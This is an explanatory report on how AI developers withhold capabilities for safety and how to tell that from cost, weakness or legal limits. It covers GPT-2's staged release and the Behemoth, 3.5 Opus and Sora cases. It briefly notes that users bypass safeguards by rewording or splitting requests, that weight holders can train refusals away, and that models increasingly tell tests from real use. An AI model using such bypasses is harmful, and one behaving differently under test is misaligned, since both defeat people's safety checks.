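# How AI labs hold back capabilities for safety, and how to tell restraint from technical limits

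## What counts as holding back a capability for safety

Capability restraint, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a developer's choice not to build, use or release an ability that it has or could have at acceptable cost. The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all withheld some of their work from the public, often citing safety. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page report on the model with no intention of releasing it to the public.

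Outsiders have trouble judging whether a company withheld a model because it was too dangerous to sell or because it was a disappointment. The company can issue the same press release in either case, and often it doesn't have to let anyone check. The difference matters for knowing how far AI has advanced and for deciding how much to trust companies to regulate themselves.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses the phrase more broadly. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), it means the ability of a whole civilisation, including governments and rival companies, to slow or steer AI when safety requires it. He calls the most powerful systems a developer has built or deployed so far its "capability frontier", and the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely its "safety range". Restraint keeps the frontier inside the range, so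 it can only be as good as the developer's knowledge of where the range ends, which is uncertain. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will restrict the right capabilities.

The words "at acceptable cost" in the definition exclude a company that cannot afford to run its model for the public. They also allow for two different cases that a user may encounter. A withheld capability is one the model has but some or all users cannot reach. An absent capability is one the model lacks, either because training failed to produce it or because the developer designed the training not to produce it.

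### Forms of restraint, from training to release

A developer can hold back at any stage of making a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Pretraining, the largest stage of training, is when a model learns to predict text and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks well.

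The earliest form of restraint is not to train the model at all, which leaves the least for outsiders to see. A developer can also train the model slowly, for instance by pausing between pretraining and RL to test it. How much a developer sacrifices by holding back depends on its competitors. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a company spends its head start on safety work and so does not fall behind, and "dropping out of the race" when a company slows or stops knowing that others will overtake it. A six-month delay is therefore much weaker evidence of concern for safety if the company has a year's lead than if it is level with its rivals.

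Developers can also hold back a capability by leaving texts that contain dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which they already filter to remove duplicates and private information. If the filtering succeeds, the model lacks the capability, so the developer cannot switch it on for a trusted customer without further training.

A company can use a trained model in-house without offering it to anyone else, which is called internal deployment. Developers increasingly do this to automate their own research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Whether it counts as restraint depends on the danger. Keeping a model in-house removes much of the risk that criminals will misuse it, but none of the risk that it will speed up the building of more powerful models. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in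 AI Regulation* (2026), in-house use also shapes which public models exist later and when. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds the possibility, which it labels speculative, that companies run their internal systems with fewer safety constraints than the ones they sell.

A company can release a model to many audiences between its own staff and the whole world. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks releases on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Under restricted access, only users whom the developer has vetted or chosen can use the model. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available in steps, by model size, group of users or function, with time to watch for harm between steps. Both depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run a copy. Stability AI, which makes image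 generators, at first let people use its Stable Diffusion model only on hosted servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

A company can also release a model to everyone but use safeguards to block some of what it does. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use or behaviour. The company may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that scans requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and flags or blocks some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users still sometimes get past safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Anyone who has the model's weights can also undo the refusals by training it further, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) treats as a reason to guard the weights.

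The last way to hold back a capability is to delay releasing a finished model. OpenAI said that it took half a year before the release of GPT-4 to study the model's safety, assess its risks and keep iterating on it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, includes this example. Six months of iteration also improves the product, so even this seemingly clear case leaves some doubt about the reason for the delay.

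Most large developers have written rules for when they will hold back a capability. These rules appear in a safety framework, a company's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sets a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger protections once a model reaches it. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Developers usually publish the results of their tests for these thresholds in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires a public report with each new release of a very large model, and developers can use a system card as that report (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

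### Other reasons the public might not have a capability

The most mundane explanation for a missing capability is that it does not work, or works in a demonstration but fails in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-release test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and calls this the "evaluation gap".

A company may also hold back a working model because it costs too much to serve. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time, and one researcher in the interview study guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would do better to keep the model for itself, whether or not it thought the model was dangerous.

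Rivals might also copy a model through distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A competitor needs only the teacher's answers to try this, so a company that fears distillation has a reason to keep its best model private and sell a smaller one.

Finally, a government may have forbidden the release. A company that complies with such an order has not restrained itself, even if it agrees with the order. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw a model called Fable 5 from sale. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, describes the episode as a decision made with "improvised authority".

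The interviews suggest how much weight insiders give each motive. The interviewers asked people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Competitive advantage came up as a reason for secrecy in 12 interviews and scarce computing power in ten. Security and the fear of the technology spreading came up in six, where distrust of other users was mixed with fear of copying. These are forecasts, not records of decisions, but they make it hard to treat safety as the default explanation. The need for revenue and investors' money, which came up in ten interviews, pushes companies towards release because it makes holding back a finished product expensive.

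### Four questions to ask of each case

Motives mix, so asking whether a company "really" cared about safety gets nowhere. It may have cared a great deal and still have lacked the chips to serve anyone. A more useful question is whether the release would have happened without the safety concern. Four questions get at it:

1. Does the capability exist? If the model cannot do the thing, the company has withheld nothing, though it may have chosen earlier not to build it.
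2. Who is denied it? The answer may be everyone outside the company, everyone but a few dozen partners, or only people who ask for certain kinds of help.
3. Would the company have released it otherwise? A release needs a product that works, chips to run it on, buyers and legal permission. Where one of these is missing, a safety concern had nothing to stop.
4. Was safety the deciding reason? Take the safety concern away, leave the fear of copying and the value of private use where they were, and see whether the release goes ahead.

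Cases are harder to classify when a company has two reasons to withhold a model, such as the model's danger and a shortage of chips. If each reason was enough alone, removing the danger would not have led to a release, so safety did not decide the matter, however sincere the concern. If the reasons were enough only together, removing either would have led to a release, so it is true but incomplete to say that safety decided it. A single fear can also involve both safety and commerce. For example, a company may fear that a rival will copy a dangerous model, which would take away sales and spread the danger.

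### What the evidence is worth

No single kind of evidence is best for all four questions. For example, a demonstration can establish that an ability exists but give no evidence of why a lab withheld it.

| Question | Weak evidence | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the capability exist? | A bare announcement | Results that others can check | Tests by outsiders with full access |
| Who is denied it? | A bare announcement | Published terms of access | Outside tests of the versions that different users get |
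| Would the company have released it otherwise? | A bare announcement | Statements on plans and capacity that carry legal liability | What the company did once the obstacle went away |
| Was safety the deciding reason? | A bare announcement | Statements on motive that carry legal liability | Costs that other motives would not explain, and later conduct |

Announcements come last throughout this report because they are easy to fake: a lab can say it held a capability back for safety without having done so. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers show good intentions, uses "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

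Demonstrated results are better evidence that a capability exists. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, which showed that the company had a capability its customers lacked, but not why they lacked it. Tests by outsiders are stronger evidence still, because the company does not pick the examples. A poor score needs careful interpretation, though, because results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and Anthropic calls this a significant limit on its own ability to assess safety in its prospectus, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

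Legal liability makes lying riskier, though how much riskier depends on the law. SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The ban would probably cover a false claim that a release was delayed because of such a danger. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and good faith is hard to disprove when a company is describing its own reasons. The penalty is also small. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue.

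Securities law discourages false claims more strongly, since investors can sue for large sums if a company misleads them about something material. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and it gave nearly a third of its 335-page filing to risks, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and leaving a risk out is more dangerous to the company than including one. The passages that fit less well with Anthropic's public image are therefore more informative. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, which suggests that it keeps releasing unless something stops it. After a close reading, the blogger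 thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors and the public want to hear different things on this point, so a claim of restraint made to both deserves more credit than one made only to the public.

Costs come next. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down or failing to deliver. It separates four mechanisms:

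- Tying hands: making a commitment in public, as a company does when it publishes a safety framework.
- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs: taking on a price that falls due over time. Sales lost in each month that a finished model stays off the market fit this description.
- Reducible costs: paying up front with a chance of earning the money back, as with research into models that people can understand better.

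Outsiders can easily overestimate what a company gives up by holding back a capability. CSET warns that commercial actors may see this loss differently from governments, and the publicity from withholding a model may be worth more to a company than the lost sales.

A company's later conduct helps show how far to trust its safety promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having done so in the form it had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. In 2026 it loosened the policy again. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments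 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. This record is a reason to trust the company's promises less, but it does not settle any particular case, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview soon after loosening its rules. A company can also look inconsistent when it is not. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, however, Anthropic never offered to slow down alone.

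### How much an announcement should change one's mind

Some arithmetic makes the difference between words and costs clearer. All the numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 30% chance that safety was the deciding reason why a company withheld some model. The company then announces that it was. If safety did decide the matter, the observer expects such an announcement 90% of the time. If something else did, the observer still expects it 75% of the time, because safety sounds better than a shortage of chips. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

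$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safety decided})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{something else decided})}$$

The old odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The announcement multiplies them by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, giving new odds of about 0.51, a probability of 34%. The observer has learned almost nothing, because the company would probably have made the announcement either way.

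A customer then offers the company a billion dollars for access, and the company refuses even though it has idle chips. The observer would expect a refusal 40% of the time if safety was the deciding reason and 8% of the time if it was not. The refusal is therefore five times as likely if safety was the deciding reason, which raises the odds to 2.57 and the probability from 34% to 72%. This calculation assumes that the announcement and the refusal are independent once the true reason is fixed. If the company had accepted, the probability would have fallen only from 34% to 25%, because on these numbers even a company with a real safety concern would accept 60% of the time.

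The size of the sacrifice is not enough by itself to show a safety motive. If the customer is a rival that might copy the model, a company with no safety concern could easily refuse the offer, say 30% of the time. If the chance that a safety-concerned company refuses stays at 40%, the ratio between the two falls from 5 to 1.33. The probability that the company is acting out of safety concern then reaches only 41%, although it has turned down the same billion dollars.

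## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model could do poorly on technical ones.

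AI researchers at the time usually released their trained models publicly. OpenAI released only a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size of the full model, and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have cited safety as a reason for keeping AI work secret.

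### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it adopted a plan to release the models in stages by size, and it completed the release in November.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
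| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first attempt at detecting them |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A trained detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

OpenAI released the smaller models first, reasoning that they write less convincingly and so can do less harm. It could watch what people did with each one and use what it learned to decide about the next size up. Because anyone could download the weights, OpenAI could delay the next release but could not take back an earlier one.

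This reasoning assumes that the dangers of a large model show up at least faintly in a smaller one. That can fail if an ability appears only at the larger size. It can also fail if criminals ignore the small model because it isn't good enough to be useful to them, since the lack of misuse is then not evidence that the large one is safe. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent.

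OpenAI partly worked around the problem by giving outside researchers the models it had not yet released. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists the four institutions OpenAI signed up. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

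### What the tests found

The Cornell results show why it mattered to test the full model directly. On a 10-point scale, people gave GPT-2's text an average credibility score of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. If the score had kept rising at the same rate for each doubling in size, the full model would have scored about 7.3, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have made its text seem more credible than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small final increase as a reason for going ahead. An earlier Cornell result had made the company more cautious. In that test, a person picked out some of GPT-2's better news articles, as a propagandist would, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

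The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and these versions could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that anyone was trying to. OpenAI looked for real cases of misuse and found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual instances. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

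Automated detection worked less well than OpenAI had hoped. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million genuine posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. Larger models' text was also harder to detect, so OpenAI expected the problem to grow.

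The work on bias made the least progress. OpenAI probed the model for gender, racial and religious biases and published a summary with the weights, but called the probes incomplete and asked for common standards. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, recommended ways for developers to coordinate on publication. According to MIT Technology Review, the company considered both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating.

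### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction from academics in the field was largely negative, with the view that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS", according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

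OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that the company was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

The best evidence on OpenAI's motive comes from *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior member of OpenAI told him that the company withheld the model partly over concerns about misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". Staff expected more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding some back. They had also seen a January 2019 Google blog post that listed writing long, realistic articles as an exciting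 application, and they wanted to shape the discussion first.

The critics were partly right. OpenAI did want attention, though on this account it was for a cause. People describing their own employer's motives have reason to be generous, but the accusation of hype is also weak evidence by itself. Shevlane points out that a lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming that the model is newly powerful, so rivals for scientific credit will hear a boast even when the lab is sincere.

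### Harm to open research

Hugh Zhang of Stanford made a fuller case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, because awareness protects people only from the deceptive kind. People who know that photographs can be faked, for example, are harder to fool. He argued that society should therefore make deceptive technologies familiar, as it did with Photoshop. Zhang added that open models let researchers check and build on each other's work. He allowed that a short delay might sometimes be wise, but asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

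The Photoshop argument works better for forged articles meant to fool readers than for spam or abuse, where the harm comes from volume and even a sceptical public still has to sort through it. Zhang also argued that the samples were too incoherent to misuse, but he had to add a correction because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected outputs. The right ones were much closer in quality to the samples OpenAI had showcased.

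Rowan Zellers, who led a rival project called Grover, thought withholding the model was the greater danger, because researchers needed to study it to build defences against it. OpenAI's sample outputs and partnerships partly addressed this concern, but most researchers still had no access to the larger models for months.

### Easy replication

Critics also said that withholding was pointless because others would soon build the same thing. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to allow time for discussion.

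Several groups soon put this to the test:

- **Grover.** Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started in April and published in late May. They trained their model on news articles so that it would write fake ones, and readers trusted its propaganda more than propaganda by humans. The team held back the largest version but emailed it to researchers who asked, after a web search on the person's name. It also published the training code.
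- **Connor Leahy.** In June this undergraduate in Germany announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 in about 200 hours, with some $43,000 of computing that Google gave him free. He planned to release it. A call with OpenAI's policy chief, Jack Clark, did not change his mind, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him that he would be undermining a useful norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.
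- **Two Brown University students.** In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a model that came close to the full GPT-2 in performance. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training at about $50,000, and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.
- **Salesforce.** In September the software company released a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of a conspiracy-theory forum.

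Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google helped because it wanted to show how easily researchers could train large models on its chips.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2. The critics were right that students could replicate the model, but replication took longer than they expected. Grover and the Salesforce model also exposed a weakness in staging by size. The number of parameters is a poor measure of danger, because a model trained on news or designed to let users steer it can be much better suited to propaganda than another model of the same size.

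Other developers followed OpenAI's lead for mixed reasons, and some evidently did not share its concerns. Hugging Face, a company committed to openness in AI, waited to release a larger model until OpenAI had done so. One employee told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, which would probably release its own soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs matched OpenAI's release sizes out of respect, though it said that people exaggerated the fake-news risk. Nvidia trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters and kept the weights private. An OpenAI interviewee attributed that decision to fear of bad press.

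### Was the caution justified?

GPT-2 is an unusually clear case on three of the four questions. The capability existed, as anyone could confirm by downloading the full model in November 2019. Until then, OpenAI withheld it from the general public and most researchers, but gave access to some journalists and four partner institutions. OpenAI would very probably have released the model otherwise. It had released GPT-2's predecessor the year before, openness was the norm in the field, and users would run the model on their own machines, so OpenAI needed no spare chips to serve them.

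Safety was probably the deciding reason for withholding GPT-2 in February, if safety includes wanting to set a precedent for more dangerous models. It explains the last months of delay less well. By September the public could download comparable models, so withholding GPT-2 did little to protect people. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to complete a test case. A senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release.

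The expected wave of machine-written disinformation did not appear while OpenAI held the model back, or in the weeks after others published equivalents. Its absence in those later weeks suggests that the delay prevented little direct harm, because withholding the model cannot explain it.

Whether the delay was a mistake depends on what OpenAI knew in February, when it had to decide. Suppose it had put the chance of serious harm at 5% (an invented figure). Even if that estimate was exactly right, nothing would go wrong 19 times out of 20, so a year without serious harm is almost no evidence that the true risk was zero. People who value open science differently will disagree about whether a 5% risk justified delaying research by a few months. The argument continued in 2025, when Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the launch in its new post on its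 approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

### From withholding to safeguards

In 2019 the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that staged release had been useful for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent. Staged release mostly did not become the norm over the next several years. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how developers instead settled on releasing models with safeguards. They paid testers to attack a model before launch, trained it to refuse harmful requests and published system cards.

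OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers. Unlike with GPT-2, the company could watch for misuse, limit how much each customer used the model and cut customers off, without releasing the weights. It could also charge for access, so the arrangement suited its business as well as its safety policy. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later found that access to language models had tended to narrow after 2019, especially for large companies' most powerful systems. Meta was an exception, releasing the weights of its LLaMA models.

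Some companies continued to withhold models, but more quietly. In January 2020, Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot while it worked on safety and bias. But according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer again declared a system too dangerous for the public until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

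## Models delayed or dropped for reasons other than safety

Between GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, developers delayed and dropped models, usually without calling them dangerous. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 but kept putting off its release, reportedly because of weak results. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but never sold it, reportedly because of the cost of serving customers. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its video product Sora, which hundreds of thousands of people still used, reportedly because of a chip shortage. An outsider could have mistaken any of these decisions for safety restraint, so they are useful to compare with the later cases in which companies did cite safety.

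### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and described a much larger one, Behemoth, which it had used to train them. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, Meta claimed that Behemoth did better than leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody outside Meta could run Behemoth to check the scores.

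Meta had planned internally to release the model at its first conference for AI developers that April, then in June. In May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay, to the autumn or later. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), a newswire copy of the story, cites sources who said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that staff doubted whether the gains over earlier versions justified a public release. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) adds that the company worried about falling short of its earlier claims. Meta did not comment. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date. Meta did not release the model that autumn.

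The explanation is plausible but thinly sourced. The many outlets that carried it were all repeating the Journal, whose sources were anonymous. The Journal's report also didn't make clear how small the gains were. Good benchmark scores don't contradict the explanation, since a company picks which scores to publish, and a model can beat its rivals on some tests without being much better to use. Meta may also have narrowed the gap between Behemoth and its smaller models, Scout and Maverick, by using Behemoth to help train them. Anyone could already download those two models.

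If the Journal was right, Meta had built Behemoth, but the model was not enough of an improvement to justify a release, so there was no such improvement to withhold for safety reasons.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sold its Claude 3 models in three sizes, from smallest to largest: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, compared an archived copy of Anthropic's list of models with the live page and found that 3.5 Opus was still listed as forthcoming on 8 October but had been removed by 22 October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

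Bloomberg reported that the timetable for 3.5 Opus had slipped, and both Bloomberg and The Information described disappointment at the leading labs with their recent large training runs. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagreed. It reported that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, that the model performed well, and that Anthropic used it in-house to write training data for an improved 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers during training. It argued that selling Opus as well made no economic sense because Sonnet had become much better and still cost about the same to run. The analysis named no source for this account.

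Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, thought both accounts could be true. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for 3.5 Sonnet. Lee argued that some customers would have paid even a high price for a dramatically better model. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best model.

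The two accounts, that a model costs too much to serve and that it isn't good enough, are hard to separate because they can describe the same problem. Suppose an Opus model needs five times as much computing per token as a Sonnet, in line with those prices. Chips that could produce 5 billion Sonnet tokens could then produce 1 billion Opus tokens, and either would bring in $75,000. But if Opus is only slightly better, customers might pay only twice Sonnet's price for it, and the same chips would earn $30,000 from Opus.

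Amodei seemed to deny the SemiAnalysis account in January 2025, when he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a rejection of the Opus story. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months earlier, which means roughly the first four months of 2024. That fits the Sonnet released in June, whereas Patel and colleagues were writing about the improved one released in October. The denial may therefore be true without contradicting their claim. In the same essay, Amodei mentioned that companies sometimes train larger models that "needed more than one try to get right", without saying which.

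Anthropic very probably trained Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it from customers because selling it would have been unprofitable. The model's quality is unknown. Anthropic never released it under that name, and the next Opus it sold was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It has kept selling expensive models under the Opus name. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 costs more per task than most other models. Anthropic was evidently willing to sell an expensive model when it expected customers to pay for it, although the Opus name doesn't guarantee that the newer models are as large.

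### Sora

Sora clearly worked, because the public used it. OpenAI previewed the video generator in February 2024 and launched a much-improved version with its own app in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the new version the company's flagship model for video and audio. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would close the app, the website and the API, and would not offer video in ChatGPT either.

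OpenAI's first announcement left room for speculation about why it was discontinuing Sora, but its later statements were direct. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company told reporters it was narrowing its focus and that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

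The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), which reported that OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Sora was losing about a million dollars a day, and its worldwide users had peaked at about a million before falling below 500,000. OpenAI was about to train a new video model for ChatGPT but cancelled it after working out the cost. Technical weakness may also have contributed, since industry sources told Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, that Sora lagged behind competing models.

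The daily loss figure comes from one unnamed person and the user numbers from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, so neither is exact. It is also unclear how much the legal risk mattered. The estates of Martin Luther King Jr. and other public figures had complained about videos that users made of them. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) notes that the closure removed a category of copyright and safety exposure before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

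Three details suggest that safety was not the deciding reason for discontinuing Sora. Some employees had worried about the safety of AI-generated videos before the app's launch, and OpenAI launched it anyway. In March, OpenAI was weeks away from licensing Sora to Hollywood studios and was testing a version with safeguards for companies. A developer worried about deepfakes could have closed the public app and kept the studios as customers, but OpenAI dropped both. Finally, OpenAI did not cut off access quickly. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and 24 September, six months after the announcement, for the API.

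Later in 2026, *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* in The Information reported that OpenAI meant to bring the model back, so OpenAI could probably still make one.

### How each case could pass for restraint

Behemoth could have seemed too powerful to release, because Meta said it beat the best competitors and used it in-house but kept it from the public. Fortune thought Meta might still release it sooner with limited capabilities. If Meta had done that, outsiders could easily have mistaken a weak model for a strong one with some capabilities deliberately disabled.

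Claude 3.5 Opus would have been even easier to mistake for a model held back for safety, because Anthropic had built its reputation on caution and had a published policy for holding back dangerous models. When a promised model disappears from a company's website but staff keep using it, outsiders can't tell whether the company fears misuse or can't make money on it. They face the same problem with the models that companies kept internal in 2026.

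The timing of Sora's closure suggested a safety motive. OpenAI released new safety tools for the product two days before announcing the closure, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. When staff were told of the closure, they also learned that Altman was handing oversight of safety to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. This was reportedly to free Altman to raise money and find computing power. OpenAI also gave up a planned billion-dollar investment from Disney, but this is weak evidence of a safety motive because the company was short of chips. It was also raising more than $120 billion from other investors, so Disney's money would have added less than 1%.

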